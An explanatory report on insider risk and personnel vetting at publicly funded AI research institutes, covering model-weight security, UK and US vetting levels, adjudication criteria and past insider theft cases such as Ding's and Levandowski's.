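# Insider Risk and Personnel Vetting at Publicly Funded AI Research Institutes

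## What public AI institutes hold and who works in them

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorized access to an organization causes harm through that access, whether on purpose, under pressure or by carelessness. The usual first defense is personnel vetting, which examines a person's identity, history, ties and conduct to help an employer decide whether to grant or continue access. Publicly funded AI research institutes are newer to the problem than banks and arms makers, which have long vetted people. The institutes recruit worldwide, take in students and visitors, and publish much of their research. In the past few years, some have also begun to work with AI models that private companies have not released. An institute that does no vetting may lose something it cannot get back, but clumsy vetting can wreck careers and drive away the researchers it depends on. This happened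 at US universities between 2018 and 2022, when the Justice Department prosecuted academics over undeclared foreign ties under its China Initiative and many of the cases failed.

### Weights, insiders and clearances

An AI model like those behind chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing the safeguards the developer trained into it.

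A copy of a model is valuable to a thief because training is expensive and running the finished model is cheap. RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and the unpublished engineering. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief with $1,000 could therefore generate about 150 million words, with no developer monitoring the model's use. These figures are old by the standards of the field.

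Weights are also awkward to steal. Those of a leading model fill terabytes, too much for anyone to memorize, and RAND points out that most people who use a model in their work never need to read the full file. Engineers can therefore put the weights behind an interface that answers queries and resists copying. The model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill, is harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many more people need to know it. Technical barriers do very little to protect what people know, so an institute has to protect that knowledge mostly through its choice of whom to admit.

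An insider is anyone with authorized access, including staff, students, contractors and visitors. Some specialists use the word more narrowly. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reserves it for people who abuse an organization's trust in ways that could do damage. The broader sense suits vetting better, because access has to be decided before any abuse occurs, and most people with access will never abuse it. Martin and Mercer also distinguish people by how deliberately they act and by how far an outside party manipulates, directs or coerces them, and any vetting scheme needs both distinctions. A researcher who sells a file, one whose family a foreign state has threatened and one who leaves a password in a shared notebook may all cause the same loss, but the same check would not catch all three. Martin and Mercer write that much of personnel security rests on custom and has only limited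 evidence behind it.

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified or similarly protected material. It is more specific than vetting, which an employer can also do.

### Three kinds of institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests companies' models before release. It studies what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offers recruits pre-release access to several leading models.

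The AI Security Institute certainly employs people who can query unreleased models, but its publications do not make clear whether it is also a weight-holding institute, meaning a public body that stores unreleased weights, its own or another developer's. Its job advertisement for a *Software Engineer* describes hosting open-weights models, which anyone can download, on its own platform. The same advertisement mentions debugging a test of a leading model when the developer changes its software kit. A tester can do this work by sending queries while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In another advertisement, for a *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*, the institute sought someone to build "custody controls for model weights", without specifying whose. These could be public weights, versions that the institute has modified itself, or a company's weights.

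Query access deserves protection too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, and a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be useful to an attacker. They also stress that the institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, and developers can again share models with London without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That episode had nothing to do with a leak, but a serious insider case would give developers a reason to stop sharing their models.

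A national laboratory may hold a company's unpublished model weights. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for researchers at Los Alamos and two other US nuclear weapons laboratories. The public could already pay to query models of that series, but OpenAI had not published their weights, so a copy at Los Alamos means that a second organization has to keep them secret. Other US national laboratories train their own scientific models.

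Universities and consortia often train models to give them away. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Anyone may download the weights, and the developers documented the training data and code so that others could repeat the work.

### How long the secret lasts

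A project like Apertus needs to keep its model weights secret only until it releases them. After that, it doesn't need to vet researchers to protect the weights' confidentiality. RAND left public models out of its study of weight security, reasoning that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. Before release, the team may still be testing the model for dangerous abilities and may decide to change it or hold it back, and a theft would take that decision out of the team's hands. An insider could also tamper with the weights before release. Tampering remains a concern afterward because users need to know that the file they download is the one the institute made, but signing the file and checking the signature addresses much of that concern.

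A company's unreleased weights have no such date. Weights are unreleased if the company has never published them, though it may sell access to the model to millions of customers. The company keeps them secret for as long as it wants an advantage from them or fears their misuse. An institute that holds a copy has to guard it from the day it arrives until someone deletes the last backup, through every change of staff. The length of that period affects vetting as much as the value of the file does, because a check made when a person joined may be several years old by the time it matters.

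### Staff, students and guests

Unlike most government offices that handle sensitive material, the AI Security Institute only partly restricts who may apply. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by holding Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. The looser rule therefore covers the people who work most closely with the models. The likely reason is that the institute competes with AI companies for the same few engineers and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, pays less. It partly makes up for the lower pay by promising recruits opportunities to publish and to collaborate with outsiders. Every recruit must pass a baseline background check, and some posts require higher levels of vetting.

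An institute can also host many visiting researchers, who work there for a limited time while another body employs, funds or enrolls them. One example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, where the US government placed its own AI model-testing team in 2023. NIST reports more than 2,800 federal employees and 3,200 visiting associates at its headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and 560 employees and 940 "contractors and visiting associates" at its campus in Boulder, Colorado. Together, the two sites have about 3,360 employees and 4,140 others, though the second total includes an unknown number of contractors at Boulder. At Gaithersburg, visiting associates alone outnumber employees.

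The employee figures in these totals are probably out of date. NIST had lost more than 700 positions since the start of 2025, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Guest numbers may also have fallen, because NIST moved in early 2026 to limit how long non-citizens can stay.

Older counts of NIST's workforce differ widely. Child's *Providing NIST Guest Researchers with the Tools they Need* reports 3,883 guest researchers in fiscal 2019. For fiscal 2016, the University of Colorado Boulder reported 3,273 NIST employees and 5,550 full-time and part-time associates. In January 2017, NIST's website listed about 3,400 employees and about 2,700 associates, which is roughly half the university's count of associates and would put employees in the majority. Part-timers and contractors may explain much of the difference. The discrepancy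 matters for vetting because an institute has to decide who counts as a guest before it can check them.

Written definitions of "guest researcher" vary. Child describes a foreign guest researcher as a non-citizen sponsored by an organization other than NIST. According to NIST's *Visitor Centers*, however, the term also covers foreigners who work at NIST under its own grants and contracts, so NIST funds some guests and other organizations fund others. NIST requires its associates to complete its own security forms, and only a NIST employee may host a foreign visitor. But NIST does not employ guests who are paid by a university or company, so it can end their access but must leave any further discipline to someone else.

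Graduate students can do their research at NIST while a partner university enrolls them and awards the degree. Two of these partners, the University of Maryland and the University of Colorado Boulder, had 33 international students at NIST between them, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Maryland had a further 20 postdocs and 11 senior scientists from abroad. A doctorate often takes five years or more, so a visiting student can easily stay longer than an employee. NIST describes its program for foreign associates as one for short-term collaborations, but scientists there told Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) that some international researchers had stayed for ten years or longer. Others work at institutes that NIST runs jointly with universities, such as the physics institute JILA in Boulder. NIST does not provide the physical security there,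 according to its *Visitor Information*.

NIST researchers estimated for Physics Today that several hundred of the roughly 7,500 people on the institute's two campuses were not US citizens. Most of the guests must therefore be Americans, and a scheme that checked only foreign visitors would miss most visitors. The NIST totals cover work ranging from atomic clocks to fire research, and the great majority of guests presumably never work with an AI model, so the totals should not be read as a count of people with access to one.

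### What a cleared contractor must do

An American company that wants classified defense work first needs a facility clearance, which is a government finding that the company is fit to hold secrets. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for the clearance. The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a federal regulation since 2021, requires the company to declare foreign ownership and influence and accept measures to contain them. The company must also appoint cleared officials to run its security and its insider threat program, train its cleared staff to recognize warning signs, and monitor activity on its classified networks.

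Employees who need classified access fill in a long federal questionnaire about where they have lived, whom they know abroad, what they owe and whether they have used drugs. Government investigators check the answers, and government officials decide whether to grant the clearance. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, with a narrow exception for non-citizens who have rare skills. Cleared employees must report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, and the government keeps checking their criminal and financial records. They may see only the classified information their work requires. A contractor needs the government's approval before it tells the public about work on a classified contract, including the unclassified parts.

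Little of this applies to an institute whose doctoral students must publish to graduate and whose best engineer may hold a foreign passport. The contrast is less sharp at Los Alamos, which a contractor runs for the Energy Department and where many employees hold clearances. It is also less sharp at defense companies than outsiders tend to assume, because employees who never handle classified material don't need a clearance.

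Unlike most institutes, the contractor has a government to investigate its staff. US clearances exist for information that the government has classified, and a private company's model weights do not become classified just because they are valuable. Being part of a ministry helps. When Britain's AI Security Institute advertised a security post in July 2026, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, it offered to sponsor the successful candidate for clearance. A university consortium can make that offer only if a government body agrees to back it.

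## What insiders have taken from AI and research organizations

A government background investigation helps an institute only if it identifies people who would later steal. The few past cases, most of them from companies, give some idea of whether it would. No publicly known case involves an insider stealing unreleased model weights from a publicly funded institute.

Model weights have leaked after companies shared them with outside researchers and customers. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly online. Meta never publicly named the leaker. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. An institute that holds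 a company's weights is in much the same position as that customer, because the company has to rely on the institute's choice of staff.

In all but one of the court cases below, insiders took design documents and research data. The remaining case, which has yet to go to trial, involves the alleged recording of meetings.

### Thefts from companies

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software that helps the chips in its data centers run AI efficiently. His job entitled him to read confidential material about the hardware, the software that manages it and the models that run on it. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google monitored file transfers,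 but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. He uploaded more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023. The trade secrets in the indictment were chip designs and data center software, not model weights.

Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he sent more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files. On December 29, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, according to The Wire China. He had presented himself to investors there as the head of his own company. Google searched his older logs only after the tip, and found the first uploads 19 months after they began. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China. Ding had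 already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage verdicts but left the theft verdicts in place, finding a lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026)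 gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that his lawyers told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

A check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing of concern, because a Chinese startup did not offer him the job of chief technology officer until June 2022. He founded his own company the following year, and in late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did not tell Google about either company.

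Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, had access to its design files. In December 2015, after about eight years at Google, he downloaded thousands of them. He left the next month and started a self-driving truck company, which Uber soon bought. Google's car unit found out partly by luck, when a supplier copied one of the unit's engineers on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled the unit's own. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. The court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. No foreign state was involved, and a check at hiring could hardly have predicted a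 dispute between two American companies years later.

Chenguang Gong, a chip designer, worked for only about three months in 2023 at a research and development company near Los Angeles. He had access to designs for sensors that detect missile launches and help fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. He transferred more than 3,600 files, many of them to personal storage devices after he had accepted a job with a competitor. The company dismissed him that April, and investigators later recovered files from his devices. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice.

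Prosecutors said Gong applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programs between 2014 and 2022, while he worked for other American employers. Asking him about such applications in January 2023 might have revealed them, if he had answered truthfully. A rule admitting only US citizens would not have stopped him, because he holds both US and Chinese citizenship.

### Two cases from public institutes

In April 2018, a senior researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large state-funded laboratory, emailed a Chinese company some of the data he held for his work on making fluorine compounds. Police did not arrest him until June 2023, and it is unclear from press accounts how investigators first learned of the email. A Tokyo court convicted him in February 2025 of disclosing a trade secret and gave him a suspended prison sentence. He had joined AIST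 in 2002, so any check at hiring would have been 16 years old when he sent the email. Japanese newspapers reported that he also held a professorship in Beijing while at AIST, which regular questions about outside posts might have revealed.

The other case comes from KAIST, South Korea's leading state-funded science and technology university. A professor there led research on lidar, the laser sensing that many self-driving cars use to measure distance. Between 2017 and 2020 he uploaded 72 research files where people at a Chinese university could read them. The science ministry referred him to prosecutors in 2020. The first court suspended his sentence, an appeals court then imposed two years in prison, and South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence in 2024. He joined a Chinese talent program in 2017, well into his career at KAIST, so a hiring check would have missed this too.

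Both men passed on work from their own laboratories, in quantities small enough to send over an ordinary internet connection, and neither had to get around a technical barrier. An interface that restricts access to model weights would not stop a senior scientist from emailing the group's results to outsiders.

### An allegation awaiting trial

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that in late September 2026 he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter. OpenAI staff found the device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. The room had no camera when the recorder was hidden, but OpenAI then installed one, which filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI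 conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Prosecutors say they found dozens of September recordings from OpenAI on his personal computer, many with discussions of what may be trade secrets, but they have not charged him with stealing any. His lawyer wrote in a court motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. A judge approved his release on a $1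 million bond on November 24, and jury selection begins on January 20, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

It is unclear whether a hiring check could have raised a concern, because some of the relevant facts are disputed or not public. Alfozan had previously worked at Meta, which would have reassured most employers. He is also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, though it is unclear whether he already was when OpenAI hired him. Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project in his home country, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). An employer can ask about outside posts but cannot normally read an applicant's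 private messages, and many researchers who work abroad receive job offers from their home countries.

Undisclosed ties should be treated separately from both proven and alleged theft. Ding both hid his companies and stole, but prosecutors accused several of the China Initiative academics only of hiding foreign ties. Including those academics in a count of research thefts would inflate it.

In the five proven cases, the interval between hiring and the first known theft ranged from under three months (Gong) to 16 years (the AIST researcher). Ding's was three years. Levandowski and Gong took files shortly before changing jobs. So did Peter Kisang Kim, a Broadcom engineer who then used the company's secrets at a startup based in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Ding copied the files to his own computer less than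 two weeks before he resigned. An institute that can afford only one extra check would probably do better to review the download logs of departing staff than to look further into the past of new recruits.

### The critical path

The best-known account of how a trusted employee comes to do harm is the "critical path", which Eric Shaw, a psychologist, and Laura Sellers set out in 2015 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. It begins with a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules, a psychiatric disorder or troubling associates. Stress from work, money or family comes next. The person then starts to behave in ways that worry others, for instance by breaking security rules or hiding travel. Finally, the employer responds badly, either by ignoring the behavior or by handling it so clumsily that the person's grievance grows. The risk rises as these factors accumulate, and at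 each stage a manager can help the person or restrict their access.

The most relevant case comes from a public laboratory outside AI. Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he took anthrax spores from his laboratory and mailed the letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A panel of outside experts later reviewed his psychiatric records and found a history of mental illness and criminal behavior from before the Army hired him, serious enough to disqualify him from a clearance had officials known of it. He was under strain at work because his anthrax vaccine program was in trouble, and he had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague. He had given the Army permission to consult his medical records, but nobody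 followed up. If the FBI was right, a thorough check at hiring could have prevented the attack.

Levandowski's case fits the later stages. In the summer of 2015, the head of Google's car project wrote to colleagues that the company needed to fire Levandowski because he was trying to take a group of engineers to Uber. The email came out in later litigation. Google kept him, and he downloaded the files that December. Ding's case also had warning signs and a weak response. Google accepted his signed assurance after the December uploads and did not find the earlier ones until the tip arrived three weeks later. But nothing public points to a predisposition or unusual stress in the case of Ding, who had a well-paid job and a chance at a better one, or in the cases of the AIST and KAIST researchers.

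Prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant was unhappy, so court papers may leave out the earlier stages of the critical path. More seriously, the model comes from studying known offenders. Investigators who look back through any thief's life will find a debt, a divorce or a dispute with a manager, but they would find the same in the lives of many colleagues who stole nothing. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much any of these signs raises the risk. An institute can still use the critical path to guide its own conduct, though it is a much poorer guide to which applicants to reject. Employers control how they respond to a worrying report, and in both Google cases a firmer response could have limited the damage.

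### Motives without a foreign state

In the proven cases against Ding and Levandowski, each man took his employer's documents because he wanted to build a company. Ding's startups were Chinese and he hoped for Chinese state support, but after the August ruling his convictions no longer depend on any intent to help a government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

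Resentment is another motive, and it can lead to sabotage as well as theft. In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern, a university student, whom it accused of deliberately interfering with AI model training. Chinese press reports attributed the episode to a dispute over computing resources. Students at public institutes also compete for time on shared machines.

Some people leak a model because they want others to have it, as Mistral's account of its own leak suggests. Others share information because they believe outsiders ought to know it, which their employer may see as a breach of trust. OpenAI took that view when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, though the researchers dispute its account.

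Insiders can also expose data through carelessness. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers, while publishing open-source material, had shared a link that gave access to an entire storage account, exposing 38 terabytes of data, including passwords and backups of two employees' computers. The link also allowed outsiders to change or delete files, so an attacker could have tampered with the AI models stored there. No background check would have identified those researchers as a risk. Vetting focused mainly on foreign ties would miss nearly everyone in this group of cases.

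### Why the record is thin

Only detected cases appear in the record, and detection often depended on luck. Without the tip about Beijing, Google might have kept believing that Ding had taken only the files he uploaded in December 2023. Levandowski's conduct began to come to light because of a misdirected email. More careful thieves, or those who left on good terms, may have gone unnoticed, so the known cases probably overrepresent clumsy ones.

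Companies dominate the record partly because they have more to gain from going to court. Trade secret law protects information that has economic value and that its owner has kept secret. A company can usually show both, but a university that publishes most of its work may struggle to prove either. The university may also let a researcher leave quietly rather than explain a leak to its funders. Few public institutes log file transfers as closely as Google does, and many would have had no record of uploads like Ding's.

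The share of cases linked to China is also a poor guide to the share of thefts that were, because US investigators spent years looking for such links in particular and so were more likely to find them. The cases do not show how common theft is either, because nobody knows how many people had similar access and took nothing, though they must be the great majority.

Cases also enter the record late. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, and police took five years to arrest the AIST researcher. Public institutes have handled companies' unreleased models for only a few years, so a theft from one of these institutes could already have happened unnoticed.

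## Deciding who may reach the weights and how deeply to vet them

A hiring check would have missed most of the known thieves, so an institute should first reduce the number of people who can copy the weights. Someone without that access cannot steal the weights, even if the institute was wrong to trust that person. The institute should then vet people more deeply the more harm they could do in their posts. This order also limits the slowest and most intrusive checks to a handful of people.

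### Fewer people who can copy

RAND describes five levels of security for AI developers, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. The third level is the first to address insiders. There, RAND mainly advises cutting the number of people with access to the weights and having the rest work through software that resists copying. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them through a channel that limits how much data comes out. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Cutting access also helps against outside hackers, because it leaves them fewer staff accounts to hijack.

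These numbers are expert judgments, and the experts disagreed. Some of the roughly 30 specialists RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A public institute with a few dozen engineers can reach that number more easily than a company with thousands, but it may still find the cut painful. Some safety institutes exist partly to do interpretability research, the study of how a model works inside, and RAND concedes that popular software for this research gives its users full access to the weights.

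Limiting how much data researchers can take out eases the conflict. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may run any code on the weights but can take out only one gigabyte of results a month, so one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. A thief could compress the weights or take only the most useful part, so RAND advises institutions to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to a little over eight years. The number of approved researchers still matters even when the limit works, because 50 people with the same allowance could remove the model in two months if they all conspired or a hacker controlled all their accounts.

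### Why querying is a different risk

Someone who copies the weights has the whole model permanently, while someone who queries it receives only its answers. The developer can log every one of that user's requests and close the account.

Querying still carries risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. A tester with "black-box" access sends prompts and reads the output. A tester with "grey-box" access may also see the probabilities behind each word or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. "White-box" access includes the weights. Deeper access allows more rigorous tests but exposes the developer to more risk. The paper, written with Google's support, covers private evaluators and leaves out government bodies, but a public institute's testers use the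 same kinds of access.

Even black-box testers can do harm without stealing a file. They may work on a version of the model that has no safeguards yet, because one purpose of early tests is to find out how far it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A tester could misuse that help. Testers can also collect answers in bulk to train a rival model, or let someone else use their login. Grey-box access reveals more about the model. RAND cites a 2024 experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and others extracted part of a commercial language model through queries alone.

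An institute should therefore vet people who query unreleased models more closely than its other staff. It should also distinguish among them, since an engineer who can fine-tune a model has more power over it than a colleague who types in questions. But most of them could do less harm than someone who steals the weights, and that harm would be easier to interrupt, so their vetting can be lighter than that of people who can reach the weights.

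### The British levels

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the government's existing levels of checks. The department responsible for a post decides which level the post needs. The table combines the checks and review periods in the UK government's *National security vetting* (2024) with the residence periods for applicants on AISI's *Careers* page.

| Level | What it examines | Usual UK residence | Longest time before review |
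|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None given | None given |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | All of the above, plus a security questionnaire, the employer's own records, spent convictions and Security Service records | 2 years or more | 10 years |
| Security Check (SC) | All of the above, plus credit and financial history | 2 years or more | 10 years |
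| Developed Vetting (DV) | All of the above, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | 10 years or more | 7 years |

An unspent conviction is one that a person must still declare to most employers. The Security Service, or MI5, is Britain's domestic intelligence agency. Employers carry out the BPSS themselves, and it is not a formal clearance. The check should expose a false identity or an invented job, but it would probably have found nothing against an applicant like Linwei Ding.

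The CTC is an awkward fit for AI research because the government designed it for posts close to public figures at risk of attack, or with access to sites and information that terrorists might want. It includes a search of Security Service records, which could reveal a suspicion of spying, but it doesn't examine the applicant's finances. For CTC and SC, officials interview an applicant only if something remains unresolved or the Security Service recommends it. Interviews are routine only for DV and for an enhanced form of SC used for a few specified roles, so most people with SC have probably never met the officials who cleared them.

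SC is the usual level for regular access to material marked SECRET. It also covers posts whose holders could do as much damage without such access. If an institute holds a company's weights, officials can therefore justify the check by the harm a post could do, even though nobody has classified the weights.

Beyond the BPSS, AISI says it strongly prefers people eligible for a CTC, and it asks for more only where the job advertisement says so. It made SC a condition of its July 2026 post for a security engineer, who would build the controls on identity, passwords and cryptographic keys that everyone else works under. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for researchers who study how to control and investigate AI agents sets no such condition, though it offers the same early access to companies' models. Any post that results might still require SC. The difference makes sense on the principle of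 harm, because an engineer who controls permissions can give others access, while a researcher can use only the access someone has granted.

### A stricter design for private developers

In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out a tougher scheme. They belong to a non-profit task force that works with security staff from the leading AI companies. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Few public institutes will attempt that, but the draft is useful because it applies position-based vetting specifically to protecting AI models.

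Under the draft, the employer assigns every post one of five sensitivity levels and reviews the level each year, or sooner if the duties change. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access, and level 5 covers the custodians of the weights. Because the level is set for the post, a person who moves to a more sensitive post is screened again.

Staff at all five levels fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long questionnaire for US security clearances. The employer can check the answers only against sources that a private body may lawfully use. At levels 4 and 5, it also interviews the person and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1, shortening to every 13 months at level 5.

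The duties that staff accept rise more steeply:

- At levels 1 and 2, they sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the employer monitors them.
- At level 3, they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- At level 4, they give notice of travel and acknowledge that some actions need a second person's approval.
- At level 5, they follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

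UKSV, the British government's vetting agency, also expects clearance holders to report an arrest or a divorce. Those with SC or DV must report large changes in their finances as well, such as an inheritance or a bankruptcy.

An institute should not copy the whole draft. Asking a receptionist or a first-year student for a near-complete life history fits poorly with matching checks to potential harm, and it leaves the employer holding sensitive personal data it has little use for. The intervals also look arbitrary. RAND suggests screening people with access to weights every six months, while a British SC clearance can last ten years. Such large differences are consistent with Martin and Mercer's observation that much of personnel security rests on custom.

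The draft's rules for the top level are more persuasive because they assume that vetting will sometimes fail. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say that companies may need government help to do it adequately. The draft therefore requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, at least one of them a level 5 custodian. Only custodians may enter the secure area without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. A dishonest custodian would need an accomplice, or at least a careless colleague. Even a small institute could adopt a version of the two-person rule without outside permission.

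### What to make of the findings

After a background check, someone has to decide whether a cousin in Shanghai or an unpaid loan should disqualify a person from the job. Few institutes have written criteria for this. The US government's criteria are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued them as Security Executive Agent.

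SEAD-4 governs decisions on clearances and on "sensitive" posts. A post is sensitive if its holder could seriously harm national security, whether or not they see classified information. A federal agency might therefore apply SEAD-4's criteria to someone who guards a company's weights in one of the agency's laboratories. Officials judge ordinary federal recruits by separate standards of character and conduct, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. A university has no authority to make SEAD-4 decisions, but it can use the same method.

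The directive has 13 guidelines, on subjects from foreign influence to alcohol. Each sets out why the subject matters, which facts could disqualify a person and which could outweigh them. The official deciding the case, called an adjudicator, then considers the person as a whole, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time and how likely it is to happen again. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must decide against the applicant.

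Foreign relatives count against an applicant only if the contact creates a "heightened risk" that someone could pressure, manipulate or tempt the applicant. Adjudicators look at what the relative does and where the relative lives, including whether that country is known to target Americans for sensitive information. A retired parent in a friendly country would normally matter little, while a brother in a hostile country's security service would matter a great deal. Casual and infrequent contact counts in the applicant's favor, as do deep and long-standing ties to the United States and promptly reporting contacts. Dual citizenship does not disqualify an American unless it comes with a conflict of interest or an attempt to hide it.

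How much the relatives' country should count is the most contentious part. Two researchers with the same conduct and equally close families can get different decisions because their parents live in different countries. Adjudicators can defend this by pointing out that some governments do pressure relatives, but it burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

Adjudicators worry about both debt and unexplained wealth. Unpaid debts may show poor self-control or leave a person open to bribery, and wealth without a visible source may be the proceeds of crime, including espionage. Debt is less of a concern if it resulted from a cause such as illness, divorce or job loss and the person acted responsibly, or if the person is repaying it. Wealth stops being a concern once the applicant shows a lawful source.

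Financial checks may not catch many thieves in AI research. Nothing public suggests that debt drove Ding or the researchers convicted in Japan and South Korea. Many young researchers, however, have student loans. An institute that asks about money should probably do so only for the few posts where someone who took a bribe could hand over the weights, and should look for debts that a person has hidden or cannot manage.

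Adjudicators take dishonesty during vetting more seriously than many of the facts an applicant might hide. Refusing to give full and truthful answers normally leads to rejection, but an applicant who corrects an omission promptly, before anyone confronts them with it, can still be approved. Institutes should adopt the same approach because it gives applicants a reason to disclose awkward facts.

They should also copy the practice of recording mitigating facts beside the worrying ones, which forces a reviewer to explain why a particular tie matters. The requirement of loyalty to the United States makes no sense for an institute that hires worldwide. The rule that doubt counts against the applicant also transfers badly. Governments accept it for access to secrets, but an institute that applied it to everyone would turn away many innocent people, because screening is often wrong.

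### An example institute

Consider an invented institute of 300 people, counting staff, students and visitors. It stores a company's unreleased weights, and 12 people can copy them. Another 60 can query unreleased models but cannot copy anything. The remaining 228 have no access to unreleased models. A reasonable scheme might look like this:

| Group | People | Checks and conditions |
|---|---|---|
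| No access to unreleased models | 228 | Identity, right to work, employment history and, where the law allows, unspent convictions |
| Can query | 60 | The same, plus references from recent supervisors, a declaration of outside posts and funding, and logging of queries |
| Can copy weights | 12 | The same, plus interviews with the person and referees, questions about finances, notice of foreign travel, regular rescreening and a second person's approval for every copy |

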